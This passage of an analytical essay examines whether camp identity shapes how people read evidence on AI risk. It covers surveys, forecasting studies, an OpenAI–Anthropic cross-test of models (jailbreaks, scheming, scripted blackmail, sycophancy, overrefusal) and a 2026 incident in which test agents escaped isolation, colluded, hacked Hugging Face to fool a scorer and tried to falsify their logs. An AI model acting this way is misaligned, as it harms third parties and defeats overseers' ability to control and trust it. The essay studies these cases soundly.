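Tying Zika to global warming widened the gap between the groups from 0.45 to about 0.75. Tying it to immigration made hierarchical individualists the more worried group, but only by about 0.2. The groups also differed somewhat after the plain health story, so the political openings didn't create the whole division.

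The stories affected what people believed as well as how they felt. Participants who read either political story did slightly worse on 16 items about Zika, by 0.12 standard deviations. When fear of Zika suited their side, they were also more willing to accept some false statements, such as that infected people always notice symptoms soon. That claim is dangerously reassuring, because a man without symptoms can still infect a pregnant woman. But it sounds alarming, and people who accepted it seem to have responded to its tone without thinking about what it implied.

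Kahan and colleagues report that these errors were concentrated among people who were good at science. Among participants one standard deviation above average in science comprehension, the chance of wrongly believing that Europe had an outbreak was 27 percentage points higher when fear suited their side. Among average participants, the difference was about 4 points and could have been zero. The finding is similar to motivated numeracy, a claim that has mostly failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely on the finding until somebody else reproduces it.

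None of the stories changed support for policies against Zika. Most participants already favoured government action, which left little room for change. Kahan and colleagues expect that repeated exposure would eventually divide people over policy too, but the study couldn't show that because each participant read only one story, once.

The reversal might instead have happened because participants just took a cue from an advocacy group on their side. Kahan and colleagues doubt this, partly because the pattern didn't appear when they sorted people by left-right politics instead of cultural outlook, but they accept that their study can't settle it. Prior beliefs could also explain part of the reversal, because the openings made different claims about how the virus would spread. Someone who doubts global warming has a reason to discount a forecast based on it, whatever her group thinks.

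### How far the comparison goes

"Doomer" fits Kahan's definition of an antagonistic meme well, because it ties a view of the risk to a despised kind of person. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the AI industry from inside its social circles, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in June 2026 that accelerationists see a doomer as a pessimist without initiative who would have banned the Industrial Revolution and kept everyone on the farm. "Entropy worshipper" and "pro-extinctionist" also fit the definition, since they present a view about technology as hatred of humanity.

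But participants in the Zika experiment read about a danger that advocates had tied to an older quarrel, so the experiment didn't test the effect of insulting names for people who feared the virus or people who didn't. The closest parallel in AI is probably the attempt to link safety work to the "woke left" or to pandemic restrictions, which draws on existing hostility. A nickname that circulates within one industry might have a weaker or stronger effect because the people who use it know one another.

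The participants were also reading about a fairly new risk. Kahan and colleagues expect people whose feelings about a danger are already settled to be much harder to sway. Many AI researchers have argued about the risk from AI for years, so a label might matter most for newcomers. The study measured readers' worry and factual beliefs, but not how much weight a specialist gives to a test result or how people respond when they are insulted themselves. Such people might soften their views to escape the label or hold them more firmly.

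### What the labels are said to cost

Sun calls "doomer" the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She says people gain status there by building something disruptive, and some start-ups advertise the disruption. Mechanize has promised to automate all human labour, and Cluely's slogan is "Cheat on everything". She thinks the label steers impressionable young people away from safety work, which matters because very few people have the skills to build or study the most advanced models. She says technical safety research is less affected, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's dangers.

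In Kahan's terms, Sun is describing a rise in *s*, the social penalty for holding an unwelcome belief. Her account is plausible, and she has spent far more time among these people than most observers, often interviewing them on condition of anonymity. But she is reporting what she observed as a journalist and didn't measure the effect. She doesn't compare the choices of graduates who have and haven't heard the insult, and high pay for building models could produce the same shift. The interview also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers probably already believe the label does harm.

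Thorburn and colleagues had collected similar complaints in 2023. Some people worried about extinction said that anyone who raised the subject risked mockery and damage to their job prospects. People on the Ethics side said that companies had fired some of them for raising concerns about algorithms and then invested heavily in Alignment research. These harms are more serious than a nickname, but the companies may have acted to protect themselves from criticism, and the labels may have played little part.

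Labels may also make people slower to change their minds. *Some reasons to not say doomer* argues that the word turns a judgment based on present evidence into a lasting property of a person. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 80 percent can lower it to 60 after reading a good paper, but someone who identifies as a Doomer may have to leave a group to do so. The same should hold for a developer with "e/acc" in his bio, who would have to delete it in front of his followers. This is close to what identity-protective cognition predicts, but the essay gives no data to support it. The essay recommends stating the belief itself, or using "AI pessimist" if a short name is unavoidable.

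### Labels in the politics of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that would hurt smaller companies. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had admitted to fearing the technology he was helping to build. Dario Amodei rejected the accusation in a public statement. Anyone who treats the fear as only a business tactic can dismiss it without examining Clark's reasons. The computer scientist Cal Newport has since coined the term "doom trolling" for frightening messages from AI leaders, as Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’* explains. It is reasonable to ask about commercial motives, but a company can profit from a true warning.

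The insults multiplied in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic, in a series of posts about the danger of AI that drew 173 million views. A few days later Amodei called for the industry to slow down. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston, who sides with the people giving the warnings, used AI tools to help collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and sort those from several dozen accounts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All nine surged after Coxon resigned.

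Johnston traces much of this to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and the political groups the industry funds, including Andreessen's investment firm. The White House itself shared a post from a Pentagon account that set "Americanism" against effective altruism, a name the charitable movement had chosen for itself.

Johnston's figures show that the attacks increased and who made many of them, but not that anybody coordinated them, because a resignation that millions of people read about would set off a burst of posts anyway. He picked accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so he can't say how common such attacks were on Twitter as a whole, and he didn't do the same count for insults aimed at accelerationists. He acknowledges that some of the loudest critics had no known link to the industry, and that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too.

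The newsletter Dossier, writing from the other side, divides "AI Doomers" into an ideological camp of effective altruists around San Francisco and a corporate camp led by Anthropic, and accuses both of wanting to control AI themselves. Its argument has a serious basis, because rules that only a few large companies can satisfy would concentrate power in those companies, and "safety" is vague enough to cover decisions about which opinions a model may express. Dossier grants that most doomers are sincere, but it also calls them "cult members" and says, without giving an example, that plenty of them have advocated behaviour close to terrorism. Its label covers both people who want to halt AI development entirely and a company that makes money from it, although they disagree about the most important question in the debate, whether development should continue.

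Johnston and Dossier each present the other side's public arguments as cover for money or power. Torres, who belongs to neither side, suspects that "TESCREAL folks" coordinated the publicity for Coxon's resignation, much as Johnston suspects the industry of coordinating the response. Any of them could be right about the motives, but that wouldn't settle whether Coxon's warning is true. A researcher who accepted one of these stories would already have a reason to discount the next result from the other camp, and she would think she was just being careful about a source.

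## What do studies of AI researchers show?

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, and those who share one opinion on the subject tend to share others. In the few studies of this disagreement, knowing the arguments for concern explained little of it, and weeks of discussion barely reduced it. Identity-protective cognition could produce that pattern, but so could different prior beliefs. None of these studies measured how strongly people identify with a camp separately from their beliefs about AI, and no published survey of AI researchers seems to have done so.

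### Tools or agents?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts how worried they were and what they based their opinions on. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Of the respondents, roughly two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent did AI safety research.

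Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that researchers had raised in earlier interviews about AI risk. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. They also tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People with the opposite view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

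Field clustered opinions rather than people, linking two statements when their ratings had a correlation of at least 0.25, a modest threshold. Field didn't test whether the respondents fell into two separate groups, and many of them fit neither view neatly. For example, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

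The average ratings differed a lot by occupation:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
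| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The first column needs caution because it covers very few people. Nine percent of 111 would be ten, but the real number seems to be seven or eight. Field's percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 people, eight of them safety researchers, and every average in the safety column is a multiple of one seventh, as it would be if seven people had answered. One of those seven could have moved an average by more than half a point. Most of them also came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the survey. The 1.7-point gap between them and the academics is probably too large to be chance, but it may reflect that fellowship more than safety researchers in general.

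The last two rows don't match the stereotypes. The safety researchers had the most faith in current methods, and the people in industry were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. The row about existing methods also suggests an explanation that doesn't involve loyalty. People who think today's methods can produce an AI that outperforms the best human scientists, which is how Field defined AGI, have more reason to worry about it now. That belief might come from their friends, but the survey had no questions about them.

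### Are the sceptics just unfamiliar with the arguments?

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Many respondents didn't know basic terms such as "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. In the results, 21 percent knew the term well or fairly well, about 16 percent knew a little about it, and the remaining 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The abstract mistakenly says that only 21 percent had heard of it.

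People who knew the terms were more worried. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But the overall relationship is weaker than Field's conclusion implies. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity could account for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation).

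Selection could easily explain a relationship of that size. People who are already worried about AI read the safety literature, and some of them take jobs in the field. Only 20 to 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and the seven safety researchers could have made up a third of them. Those seven averaged 1.29 on the off-switch statement, which means that none of them agreed with it, so they alone could account for much of the difference between 15 and 41 percent. Prior beliefs could have the same effect, because someone who expects AGI in a hundred years has little reason to learn the vocabulary.

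Identity could also explain it. Terms like instrumental convergence circulate mainly among people who work on AI safety or argue with those who do, so knowing them partly reflects whom a researcher talks to. She might have picked up both the terms and her opinions from the same friends. A survey that records only her vocabulary and opinions can't show whether those opinions come from what she learned or from her wish to fit in.

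Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of whether unfamiliarity matters. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings:

- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on why AI might not do what people want;
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is largely about the dangers of other technologies;
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future;
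- a Wired article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison.

Respondents then rated the nine statements again. They had become slightly more concerned, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the readings didn't differ significantly in their effects. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's excerpt should have raised concern more than the Wired article did.

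It was a weak test, though. The readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past them, or about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, the margin of error on a simple comparison of two groups' ratings would be about 0.7 points either way on a five-point scale, so Field could have missed a useful effect. Field suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to change their beliefs, which fits poorly with the idea that they mainly lack information. A more ordinary possibility is that they had already heard the arguments and found them unconvincing, so the readings gave them no new evidence and no reason to change their minds.

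A longer presentation did change minds in a different population. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. For about an hour, Soares made his case, Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

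The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, 60 percent raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described their previous exposure as "expert level", none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This supports Field to the extent that the arguments can persuade people who don't know them.

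The study doesn't show that the arguments would persuade AI researchers. Most of the audience worked outside academia or had retired, and everyone had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The audience's starting median was 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. (The researchers' mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher figures.) Some people may also have wanted to please the speaker, who was one of the study's two authors, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. People who knew little about the arguments also started out about as worried as people who knew a lot. Field's explanation implies that they should have been less worried, although an audience interested enough to attend might not show the difference.

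### Two months of argument

Another way to test the unfamiliarity explanation is to give people enough time to learn the other side's arguments properly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried this twice. In 2022 its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts on threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting near-term events. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

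Hadshar, who summarised the AI forecasts with the institute, gives median probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100 of 12 percent among the experts and 2.13 percent among the superforecasters. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 and 0.38 percent. Neither group persuaded the other much. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute compared their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so this record doesn't show which group to trust.

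The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that participants in the tournament might not have had enough time to absorb unfamiliar arguments about AI while answering dozens of other questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) with an adversarial collaboration devoted to AI. In April and May 2023 they recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, chosen because they disagreed strongly. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

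At the start, the median sceptic put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. The discussion didn't cause all of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

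The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't why they still disagreed. This counts against unfamiliarity as a general explanation of disagreement about AI risk, and it is stronger evidence than Field's five-minute readings. But it isn't a direct test of Field's claim about researchers, because nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and only two were experts in a relevant field. A sceptical engineer who had never heard of instrumental convergence might have responded differently.

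### Would new evidence bring them together?

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of these would have answers by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar testing organisation would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if the testers found these abilities, and the concerned participants would worry less if they didn't.

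Nobody knew what the answer would be, so Rosenberg and colleagues averaged over both possible answers, weighting each by how likely participants thought it was. They calculated that learning the answer to this question, one of the best the two sides could find, would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5 percent.

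Bayes' rule makes this less surprising, though it may look like stubbornness. The median sceptic's probability of 0.12 percent means odds of about 0.0012, and the median concerned participant's 20 percent means odds of 0.25. To raise the sceptic's estimate to 20 percent, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with a sceptic whose estimate would rise from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. The median sceptic would need more than four independent findings of that strength. Two people could therefore weigh every new result identically until 2030 and still be far apart.

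That explains why the gap would last. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the initial difference in priors to broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and considered the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents. Neither group's assumptions are obviously unreasonable, and both would affect how someone interprets a new test result, much as beliefs about one question shape beliefs about others in Freeborn's model.

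On some questions the groups hardly disagreed. The median participant on each side put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90 percent. The sceptics gave a median 30 percent chance, and the concerned participants 40 percent, that AI would cause one of several severe harms in the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the sceptics expected change to take much longer. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Several sceptics also said that even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe was far too high. Calling the two groups "doomers" and "accelerationists" would hide most of what they agreed on and how their timelines differed.

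The result most relevant to identity is that, for each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether people like themselves would change their minds about AI risk. People protecting their place in the group might wait for others to change their minds first, but a trusted peer's change of mind is also a good reason to reconsider. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, though they mention motivated cognition as one possible reason the groups converged so little.

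The recruitment method makes the two explanations harder to separate. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and members of the wider effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants. That group therefore shared social connections as well as a belief, and nobody measured how much its members valued those connections. Recruiting equally concerned people from outside effective altruism would have helped separate the explanations.

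Small changes of mind are also normal in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars questioned said beliefs had shifted and 24 percent said they hadn't. Most of the others said it was complicated. These are self-reports, not measured changes, but they suggest the AI participants weren't unusually stubborn.

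### Have the groups converged since?

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between these professions in the first three months of forecasts. The experts still disagreed a great deal, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between them. Profession apparently explains little of this disagreement, but the experts could still fall into camps that don't follow profession.

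The clearest sign of convergence comes from a question the institute asked in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. Panellists forecast how much AI would have changed society by 2040, on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell by about half in nine months.

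The superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than the experts did, either. Their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Yet 70 percent of the superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive, compared with 58 percent of the experts. Expecting AI to advance quickly is a separate opinion from expecting it to end badly, although camp labels tend to combine the two.

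Both groups had seen AI improve in the meantime, and both revised their forecasts in the same direction. This is how people should respond if they start with different priors but broadly agree about how to weigh the evidence, and it suggests that these forecasters were not defending fixed positions. However, the superforecasters may have had little to defend, because their reputation depends on accuracy and few of them rely on an AI camp for friends or work. The groups may also have reached similar numbers through different reasoning. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute found that the groups made similar forecasts of progress but gave very different reasons.

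It is less clear whether experts and superforecasters have converged on the risk of catastrophe, the question that divided them most in 2022. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the tournament's definition of catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of such an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. The institute's summary gives no matching medians for the superforecasters. The experts' figures also can't be compared directly with the 12 percent from 2022, because the earlier question didn't specify how fast AI would progress and the earlier experts specialised in threats to humanity.

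The summary does compare the two groups on a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70 percent and the median expert at 62 percent. The superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction in 2022, now seem slightly more worried than the experts about serious accidents and attacks. But a disaster that kills 50 people is far more probable than one that kills hundreds of millions, and the groups could agree about the first and still disagree about the second.

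### Who writes papers with whom

Camps are made of relationships as well as the opinions that surveys record. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped some of those relationships by looking at who had written papers together. Roytburg and Miller collected more than 100,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to identify 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. They classified papers with only safety keywords as pure safety, those with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors in the same way and studied the 4,564 who had at least two papers in the collection.

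Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. The figure would have been about 50 percent if authors had chosen partners without regard to field. Chains of co-authors also linked the two groups less often than expected by chance. Only 16.9 percent of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

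The 83.1 percent figure overstates the division because it seems to leave out every collaboration involving a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own group. The three figures are exactly consistent with one another if only collaborations between pure authors were counted. Yet 51 percent of the authors in the network were mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both fields, which isn't what one would expect of two hostile camps.

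Roytburg and Miller argue that the connection between safety and ethics research is fragile because it depends on a few people. The 1 percent of authors with the most connections lay on 58 percent of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of that dependence therefore comes from a few researchers having very many co-authors, and it would exist even without a divide between the fields.

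The remaining division could have several causes. People who study fairness in hiring software naturally write with others who study fairness, without necessarily disliking anyone outside their field. Comparing the divide with the one between two AI fields that have no history of conflict would show whether it is unusually deep. Separation could still matter even if hostility didn't cause it, because researchers who never work together have fewer chances to learn that the other side is careful, and so to overcome the kind of distrust that O'Connor and Weatherall simulated.

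The study also offers little evidence about doomers and accelerationists. Roytburg and Miller had no category for accelerationists, and they classified authors by the words in their papers, so an engineer who thinks extinction is very unlikely would count as a safety author if she published on making models more robust. They also didn't analyse citations, which they considered too noisy. Safety and ethics researchers may therefore read each other's work more than their co-authorships suggest, though citations wouldn't show whether they trusted what they read.

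## Do researchers at rival labs read the same result differently?

Nobody seems to have published a survey comparing what employees of rival AI laboratories believe about risk, so the best available evidence is indirect and comes from what companies and commentators have written about the same models or events. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published their findings on the same day, and they agreed more than rival loyalties would predict. In 2026 OpenAI, outside investigators and many commentators explained the same break-in at Hugging Face. Their explanations varied more, but people's prior beliefs, profession and access to information predict the differences at least as well as their employer or camp does.

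### Employer, camp and profession

A researcher's employer, profession and camp, if she has one, could each affect how she reads a result, and the three don't always align. Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start his own company (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*). AFP still listed him among the sceptics in September 2026, so changing jobs doesn't seem to have changed his mind about existential danger. For a few months he worked at the same company as Alexandr Wang, who takes the dangers of superintelligence more seriously. Hinton and Bengio share LeCun's profession but disagree with him.

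People also join companies that share their views and leave those that don't. Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and then warned the public about AI. If a survey found that Anthropic's staff were more worried than Meta's, the difference might come entirely from who applied and who resigned, as it might among toxicologists in industry. A useful survey would have to follow people as they changed jobs and ask separately about their camp, their shares in the company and whether they work on safety or products. Field's survey grouped everyone in industry together, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared professions, not labs.

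The closest thing to staff-level data is "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI firms signed in July 2026. It shows that people at rival companies can support the same request, but not how common that support is at any of them, because we don't know how many employees saw the letter and chose not to sign. A large company could supply the most signatures even if a smaller share of its staff agreed. Some employees may have agreed but not signed because they feared for their jobs, and others may have signed because their colleagues had.

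### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and compared those models with its own. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own the same day. In the table, "jailbreaks" are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, and "scheming" is behaviour such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly on a test.

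| Subject | Bowman and colleagues (Anthropic) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | As well aligned as Claude or better on most tests | Among the lowest rates of scheming, but more wrong answers than Claude on factual questions |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Often helped with clearly harmful requests | Much worse than Claude at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user pushed against them |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | More resistant to harmful requests than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but Opus 4 was among the worst for encouraging delusions | Best at keeping to a developer's instructions, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks |
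| Refusals | o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4 percent of conversations | Claude declined to answer as many as 70 percent of factual questions |
| Deception | Little cause for concern apart from behaviour such as blackmail in scripted scenarios | Almost no difference between the two companies' models in scheming |

Anthropic's researchers rated OpenAI's o3 at least as highly as their own models overall, and OpenAI's researchers found that Claude did best on one of the tests OpenAI uses regularly. The companies also agreed that neither had a clear lead on deception. If employees simply defended their company, each report should have made the rival's models look worse.

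The design of the tests may explain some of this generosity. People working on particular OpenAI models had found prompts that can lead a model to ignore its developer, and OpenAI then tried them on Claude. Anthropic had written its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known weaknesses in mind. A company that builds tests around its own models' faults will tend to find that other models do better. Anthropic's tests also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage by using a text format for software tools that Anthropic had developed for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6 percent of conversations. Bowman and colleagues disclosed this, and both they and OpenAI warned against precise comparisons.

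Courtesy could be another reason. The companies exchanged results before publication, and each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models. Most of the people involved were also specialists in testing whether models misbehave, and OpenAI had designed its scheming tests with Apollo Research, whose head also helped to arrange Anthropic's side of the exercise. If these specialists belong to one camp, camp identity would predict that they agree, whatever their employers wanted. We would have learned more about camps if a team that thought the subject overblown had tested the same models.

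Anthropic and OpenAI measured different things when each reported that the other's models refused too much, so the matching complaints may be less partisan than they look. Anthropic counted refusals of harmless requests that sounded risky, such as routine security work. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the internet, and Claude often said it didn't know. OpenAI accepted that declining is better than giving a wrong answer, but complained that so many refusals made Claude less useful. On one of OpenAI's tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models, so the remaining disagreement is about how many errors a user should accept to get more answers. Each company had probably trained its models to suit its own view of that trade-off, so prior beliefs, commercial interest and loyalty would all lead to the same complaint.

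OpenAI and Anthropic differed most clearly in how they read the evidence on "reasoning models", such as o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI wrote that these models tended to do best across the exercise and took Anthropic's results as outside confirmation that reasoning helps with safety. Those results supported the claim for o3 but were less clear for o4-mini. Anthropic praised both models in its summary, but in the body of its report it grouped o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including willingness to help with misuse. OpenAI's own scheming tests showed no consistent advantage for reasoning, because the highest and lowest scheming rates among each company's models both came from reasoning models.

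OpenAI had both sets of results, so a lack of information can't explain its favourable summary. Its prior belief might, since it had reached the same conclusion in earlier internal tests. Commercial interest might too, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 that month and advertised it as bringing the benefits of reasoning to all its users. An employee's pride in the company's work would have the same effect. We can't choose between these explanations from the documents.

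Both companies also followed the bad news with good news about a newer product. OpenAI said GPT-5 had improved on misuse and on sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users too readily), and Anthropic said much the same of Claude Opus 4.1. The two rivals had the same reason to reassure their customers, so commercial interest explains this habit better than camp membership does.

### One break-in, many readings

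In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI security test escaped their isolated environment, worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses the same phrase in the title of its account, *'Warning shots' for AI*, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, uses it in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

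OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and Cotra drew different conclusions from the incident. OpenAI concluded that highly capable agents are dangerous without proper safeguards, and listed the safeguards it was adding. 80,000 Hours, which has ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, wrote that events were now bearing out arguments that had once been theoretical. Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Prior beliefs predict all three conclusions, and commercial interest also predicts OpenAI's, because a company can add safeguards and keep selling its models.

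#### What did the agents want?

In the first weeks, people with very different views believed that the model wanted to cheat on its test by stealing the answers, which turned out to be mostly wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer, said this in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said so too, and Cotra had assumed the same before she started investigating. They all had to rely on the little that the companies had disclosed. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were pressing for more, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had replied that the investigation was still going on.

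The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, and they wanted to fool it.

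OpenAI published its account on the same day and described looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. It also said that many agents already had the right answer and carried on because of what they believed about the scorer, so the two accounts seem to differ more in emphasis than about motive. Access could explain the difference. OpenAI had studied months of training, in which agents did look for solutions, but it had asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's interests could also explain it, because looking up answers is a familiar kind of cheating and sounds easier to fix than a coordinated effort to deceive the scorer.

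One of the investigators' three main findings, which could also embarrass OpenAI, was that the agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, with some small successes. OpenAI's list of four contributing patterns doesn't include this. Investigators who worry about deception are more likely to look for it and to feature it when they find it. OpenAI had a reason to play it down, since it plans to rely more heavily on monitoring its models. But OpenAI's list was about why the incident happened, so it might have left this out only because falsifying records didn't cause the attack.

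OpenAI's influence may also have made the two accounts more alike. The investigators took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. A commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to these terms and asked for the kind of independence that transport accident investigators have. Cotra's own post is much more alarming than the report she co-wrote, although she had the same evidence and employer for both. An organisation's official report is therefore a poor guide to what its writers believe.

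#### A freak event or a general problem?

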